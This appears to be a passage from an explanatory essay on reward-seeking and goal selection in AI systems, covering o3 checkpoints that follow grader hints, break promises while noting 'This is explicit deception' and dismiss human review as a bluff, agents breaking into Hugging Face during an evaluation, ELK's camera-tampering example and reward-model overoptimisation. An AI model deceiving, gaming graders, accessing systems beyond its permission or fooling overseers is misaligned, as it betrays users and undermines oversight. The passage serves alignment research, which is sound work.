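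Word associations could produce much the same pattern. In ordinary text, people try to get rewards, scores and grades and to avoid costs and losses, so a model could learn from text alone which words to move towards. Neither explanation fits the result for "evaluation" well. An evaluation should presumably matter to a model that aims to satisfy whatever judges it, and the word is not clearly negative.

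The field called "cost" is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an odd number carries the cost and the instructions ask for an even one, a model that minimises cost and a model that merely obeys will both give an even number. A better test would attach the cost to the even number. A model that understood cost as something to minimise and cared about it more than its instructions would then give an odd number. A model attracted only to words like "reward" would have no reason to disobey the instructions.

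Some variations suggest that the model was responding to more than the word "reward". When the hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, the late checkpoint worked out its meaning by reasoning alone and then followed it. The word "reward" was also in code, so it could not have influenced the model before it was decoded, though other parts of the prompt may have suggested grading. The late checkpoint also sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning. When the prompt mentioned a review, the model often persuaded itself that the threat was a bluff. These responses involve expectations about who is checking and what they will do, which a simple word association would not provide. They are good evidence that the model had some concept of being graded, but they don't show that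 the same concept guided its choices in ordinary work.

### Approval as an end or a means

A model might seek a grader's approval for its own sake or, like a schemer, as a means to some other aim. The definition Højmark and colleagues use covers both cases. A model that believes the grader likes double quotes will use them in either case, so the contrastive test can't distinguish the two.

Readers of the toy-environment post disagreed about which kind the o3 checkpoints were. One argued that following the hint so openly suggests a model that wants only reward in the current task, since a schemer would avoid such an obvious offence. The reply was that this checkpoint had not yet been trained to appear well behaved, so it might have learned that openly pursuing reward carries no penalty. It might also expect, perhaps correctly, that nobody would order an expensive retraining over a toy puzzle.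 The checkpoint's reasoning can't settle the matter, because in it the checkpoint guesses repeatedly about what the developers want it to think they want. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the researchers behind the contrastive test, says that current models probably want approval for its own sake, but that all their results fit either explanation.

They suggest teaching two copies of a model different beliefs about the grader's powers rather than its tastes. If a model stopped trying to please graders once it believed they could not affect its future, it had probably wanted their approval as a means to something else. Nobody has reported such an experiment yet, and the experimenters would have to guess what future the model cares about.

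A model might also aim at something other than the task or its grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives two examples. A model might want training to reinforce each of its individual actions, or it might want developers to deploy it, whatever its reward.

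It is similarly unclear why OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The independent evaluator METR examined the agents' reasoning and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing answer keys.

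In the contrastive test, invented articles about a grader changed how the late checkpoint wrote code and whether it kept promises. Whatever guided those choices must be connected to a concept that text can influence, because a habit that RL had built without any link to language would not have responded to the articles. It is less clear what this concept of a grader refers to. The model may have acquired false beliefs about the real process that had scored it, as Luke has false beliefs about Peano, or it may have learned about a grader that exists only in the documents. In either case, it was acting on an idea of the grader and not on the score itself, since nothing rewarded its choice of quotation marks during the test.

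Reward-seeking also doesn't require the model to change what it means by "correct" or "honest". In one published example, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint planned to break its promise and wrote, "This is explicit deception". It apparently still had the ordinary concept of deception, but broke the promise because it expected the grader to reward a finished task. Likewise, a model that answers 112 to get a reward from its grader may know that 17 × 6 is 102.

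## Using a concept learned from text as a goal

The o3 checkpoint that wrote "This is explicit deception" while planning to break a promise apparently had the ordinary concept of deception but not the goal of avoiding it. Some alignment researchers would therefore let a system learn its concepts by whatever method works best, then find the concept they want inside it and make that concept the goal. They call this selecting goals from learned knowledge. This approach can work only if the concept still refers to the same thing when a capable agent searches for ways to satisfy it.

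### Choosing a goal from existing concepts

Byrnes's version of the proposal is for agents with a separate part that evaluates plans. Developers would get the agent to think about, say, human flourishing, record its activations, and then edit the evaluating part to give a high rating to any plan that brings up the same activations. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has suggested finding a general search process inside a network and changing what it searches for. With an agent built on a language model, developers might write the goal in words.

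Supporters argue that prediction teaches richer concepts than reward, because a network can learn something from every token of a text but gets only one number for a whole attempt at a task. Allchin's agents often failed to learn a hidden state from a score alone, which is some evidence for this. The plan would also avoid the difficulty in CoinRun, where the rewards didn't determine whether the agent would pursue the coin or the end of the level, because a developer who could find the agent's representation of the coin could select it as the goal.

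Selecting a concept doesn't remove competing habits, though. In the maze experiment, editing the state that tracked the cheese only partly redirected the mouse. A concept can also change if the network keeps learning after the concept is selected. Some supporters would therefore start with a modest goal, such as letting a particular team shut the system down, before trying one as hard to define as human flourishing.

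### Caring about things one cannot see

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why it is hard to select what a person values. People mostly care about things they infer, not about what reaches their senses. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is happy, although they will never find out. Wentworth calls the inferred things latent variables. If *Z* stands for them, a simplified person chooses the action *a* that maximises

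$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(Z) \mid a\big]$$

where *u* measures how much the person values each state of affairs, and the average uses the person's own beliefs. A machine could raise this average by convincing the person that the friend is happy. But the person wants the friend to be happy, so the machine should raise *u*(*Z*) itself. To do so, it needs something in its own model of the world that matches *Z*.

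A latent variable in a person's model may correspond to nothing in the world, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts. Conversely, before anyone knew about genes, nobody's model of the world included genetic engineering, so a machine could not have asked people to rank its plans for genetic engineering. Wentworth describes a dilemma in which a machine that uses the person's model inherits the person's mistakes about the world, but a better model may not contain the things the person values.

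Even when a match exists, human judgements may not identify it. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank worlds low if their pictures show mass graves, but they can't mark a world down for a genocide that its pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

A model trained on text has an advantage here, because people also write about genocides that went unreported and say they were just as bad. The model probably represents killing separately from news about killing, but the developer still has to select the right representation.

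### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, shows how a developer could select the wrong concept without noticing. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good because they keep the diamond safe, and others because they put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

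To predict the second kind of video, the network must have represented the tampering somehow. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

Let *s* be the predictor's internal state and *v* the actions and video that a person can see. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator computes the answer from *s*. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses *v* to work out what a person would conclude. If *f* and *h* are the two procedures, then on every training example

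$$f(s) = h(v)$$

so both have the same loss. They come apart when the tampering is too clever for people to detect. The translator then reports that the diamond has gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better.

Adding cameras helps only until the system can fool them all. One training proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since a simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary with the state but don't report what the state represents.

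People write about what is true and about what other people believe, so a language model can learn both concepts from text. If a developer looks for the model's concept of truth by training a probe on statements that everyone agrees about, the probe could just as well find the concept of what people believe. Statements about common misconceptions can distinguish the two, but only where the developer knows better than most people. Neither the developer nor the writers of the text can supply correct answers to questions that nobody has got right.

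### Would different learners form the same concepts?

Finding a match would be easier if most capable learners formed similar concepts. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly that they do, because the world contains patterns that are useful to almost any learner. *The Pointers Problem* uses trees as an example. Unlike ghosts, trees have a pattern that an alien or an AI with a very different model of the world could still notice, because examining one tree tells you something about others.

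*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It predicts that larger networks will converge more, partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. A network that learns which observations occur close together can arrange its vectors so that, up to a constant,

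$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \ln\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

If *a* is four times as likely near *b* as it is in general, the right-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39. The figure is the same for pictures and captions, so both networks learn the same similarities. But real pictures and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a picture.

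To measure convergence in real networks, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each of *n* pairs, they found the *k* nearest other pairs according to each model and counted how many the two lists shared:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here *N<sub>k</sub><sup>A</sup>*(*i*) is the set of pairs that model *A* places nearest to pair *i*. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours, that score means two models share 1.6 of them on average. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours in a set of 1,024 pairs, so the agreement is above chance but far from complete.

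### How much the models agree

Later studies suggest that the agreement is mostly about broad categories. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in larger collections. With ten neighbours, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may just be another car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the agreement stayed stable.

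Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the data. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that these measures can mislead, because larger networks score higher even on unrelated data. Larger networks' activations have more dimensions, and researchers have more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which items were paired and measuring the scores that arose by chance. After the correction, the trend towards global agreement in larger models mostly disappeared. The models' activations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

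Global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports it even after such a correction, based on comparing each model's shortest network of links that joins all the items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the links two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one. They also found that the correction can remove a real global trend when researchers apply it to the best-matching layers. With fixed layers, the trend in language models kept its direction.

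Even close agreement between models can come partly from their shared architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained models were. The trained models were more alike in how they represented a problem than in how they got from the problem to an answer.

Agreement between models also doesn't establish what their concepts refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises this objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that the hypothesis could count a spurious correlation as a genuine representation. Two language models might agree about what is true because both learned what people accept as true, in which case they would also share people's mistakes.

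### Convergence between predictors and agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from networks trained to predict, classify or match recorded data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that robotics doesn't yet show the same convergence. They also acknowledge that systems built for one narrow purpose may never converge, because a shortcut may serve that purpose better than a model of reality. An agent trained on a single reward is such a system.

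The studies of agents that come closest to a test do not train them with reward. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained an agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a simple grid world. Its representations of the instructions matched those of several language models with scores of 0.70 to 0.73, nearly as high as the scores between language models. But the agent learned by imitating a program that could already carry out the instructions. The 108 instructions also combined only six verb phrases, six colours and three objects, so any two networks that distinguish these words might arrange the instructions in similar ways. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines networks that are trained to predict the results of actions, also without reward.

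Ma, Nguyen and Xu (2025), in *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions into a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Internal Emergent Symbolic Representation?*, used agents trained by reward. The training algorithm divided two simulated environments into regions, which served as the agent's internal symbols. Language models could translate some human instructions into these symbols, but their success depended heavily on how finely the algorithm had divided the environment and how complex the task was. Poor translation doesn't show that the representations differ, because two systems could have similar representations even if one can't describe the other's.

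Probes for Go terms worked about equally well on the two Go networks, which is better evidence that the two training signals lead to similar concepts. But Go's fixed rules make the same features of the board useful to any good player, and nothing comparable forces learners to agree about honesty or human welfare. AlphaZero also formed useful concepts that barely appear in human games. Researchers have therefore shown that predictors partly converge, but not that an agent trained by reward will converge on the concepts people use in text.

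### Searching for a high score

Reward models learn their concept of a good answer by imitation. They are an example of what can happen when a developer takes a concept that matches human judgement well on ordinary text and uses it as a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a system can safely optimise against such a model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models on those labels. They selected for answers with high proxy scores, using RL and a simpler search called best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They then scored the selected answers with the gold model.

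They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the resulting behaviour π had moved from the original behaviour π<sub>0</sub>:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The second quantity, the KL divergence, is large when the new behaviour favours answers that the original model would rarely have given. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000. The gold score *R* followed

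$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, separately for each method. The α term describes the gain from optimisation, and the β term describes how the gain slows and then reverses. To see the shape of the best-of-*n* curve, take α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration:

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gold score |
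|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

The gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers. Beyond that point, a wider search finds answers that score higher on the proxy but lower on the gold model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. This kind of search doesn't change the model's weights, so the problem can arise without training by reward.

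Larger proxies had a smaller β and so withstood more optimisation. The formula also implies that dividing RL into *k* equal rounds, and retraining the proxy between rounds on judgements of the model's latest answers, would raise the final gold score by β*d* ln *k* compared with a single round. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in RL also fits methods such as DPO, so the problem doesn't require a separate reward model.

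Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of human judgement can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that developers allow. Once *K* passes the logarithm of *M*, more optimisation can't help and may do harm. They tested the part about *M* with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the square root of ln *M* fitted the peak gold scores closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to it, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but either form means that data buys safety from over-optimisation slowly. Aouad and colleagues also cite work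 in which combining several reward models reduced the problem without eliminating it.

In all three studies, an AI model judged the final answers. The curves therefore measure how far a proxy departs from its judge, but do not measure whether the answers the judge approves are true. A human simulator that copied the gold model perfectly would show no over-optimisation.

### The wrong concept or a mistaken one

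A concept can be accurate on human text and still fail as the goal of a search, because the search selects for the concept's rare errors. Suppose a model writes many drafts of a difficult proof and 1 in 10,000 is correct. A detector gives full marks to every correct draft, but also to 1 in 1,000 of the wrong ones. It classifies about 99.9% of drafts correctly, but wrong drafts with full marks outnumber correct ones by about ten to one. A search that returns a draft with full marks will therefore usually return a wrong proof. RL on the detector's marks would make this worse by teaching the model to write more drafts that fool the detector. These errors are hard to predict from human text, since hardly anyone wrote it to fool this detector.

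We can describe the failure in two ways. The detector's concept may always have been about something else, such as looking like a correct proof, and the search revealed the difference. Or the concept may have been about correctness and the detector made mistakes, as a frog's detector does, according to some theories, when it responds to a pellet.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of over-optimisation that resemble these descriptions. In the simpler one, the proxy score is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*. If both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, an answer with proxy score *x* has an expected quality of

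$$x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the two variances are equal, an answer with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. Optimisation improves quality by less than the score suggests, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so errors of this kind can't explain why the gold scores eventually fell.

The other cause is that the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality only in familiar cases. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and a search will then find answers that are far too long. This looks more like a concept of the wrong thing, but it could also be a false belief about the right thing, as when a person has the concept of a good essay but wrongly thinks that long essays are good. The shape of the curve doesn't show which description is correct.

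If the concept stays fixed, a search returns the same bad answers whether the concept stands for correctness or for what human judges would accept. As with the misprinted answer key, the two differ when the model gets evidence of a mistake. Suppose a draft has a subtle gap that the judges would miss, and the model is given the output of a checking program that found it. A state that stands for correctness should become less active, while one that stands for what those judges would accept should stay active, even if other states in the model represent the gap. This test would not distinguish correctness from what a well-informed person would accept, though a developer could probably tolerate that.

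A developer could also use the result to predict how a more capable model would behave. If the goal is correctness and the model sometimes misjudges it, better reasoning should reduce the mistakes, but if the goal is what the judges would accept, better reasoning will make the model better at finding proofs that fool them.
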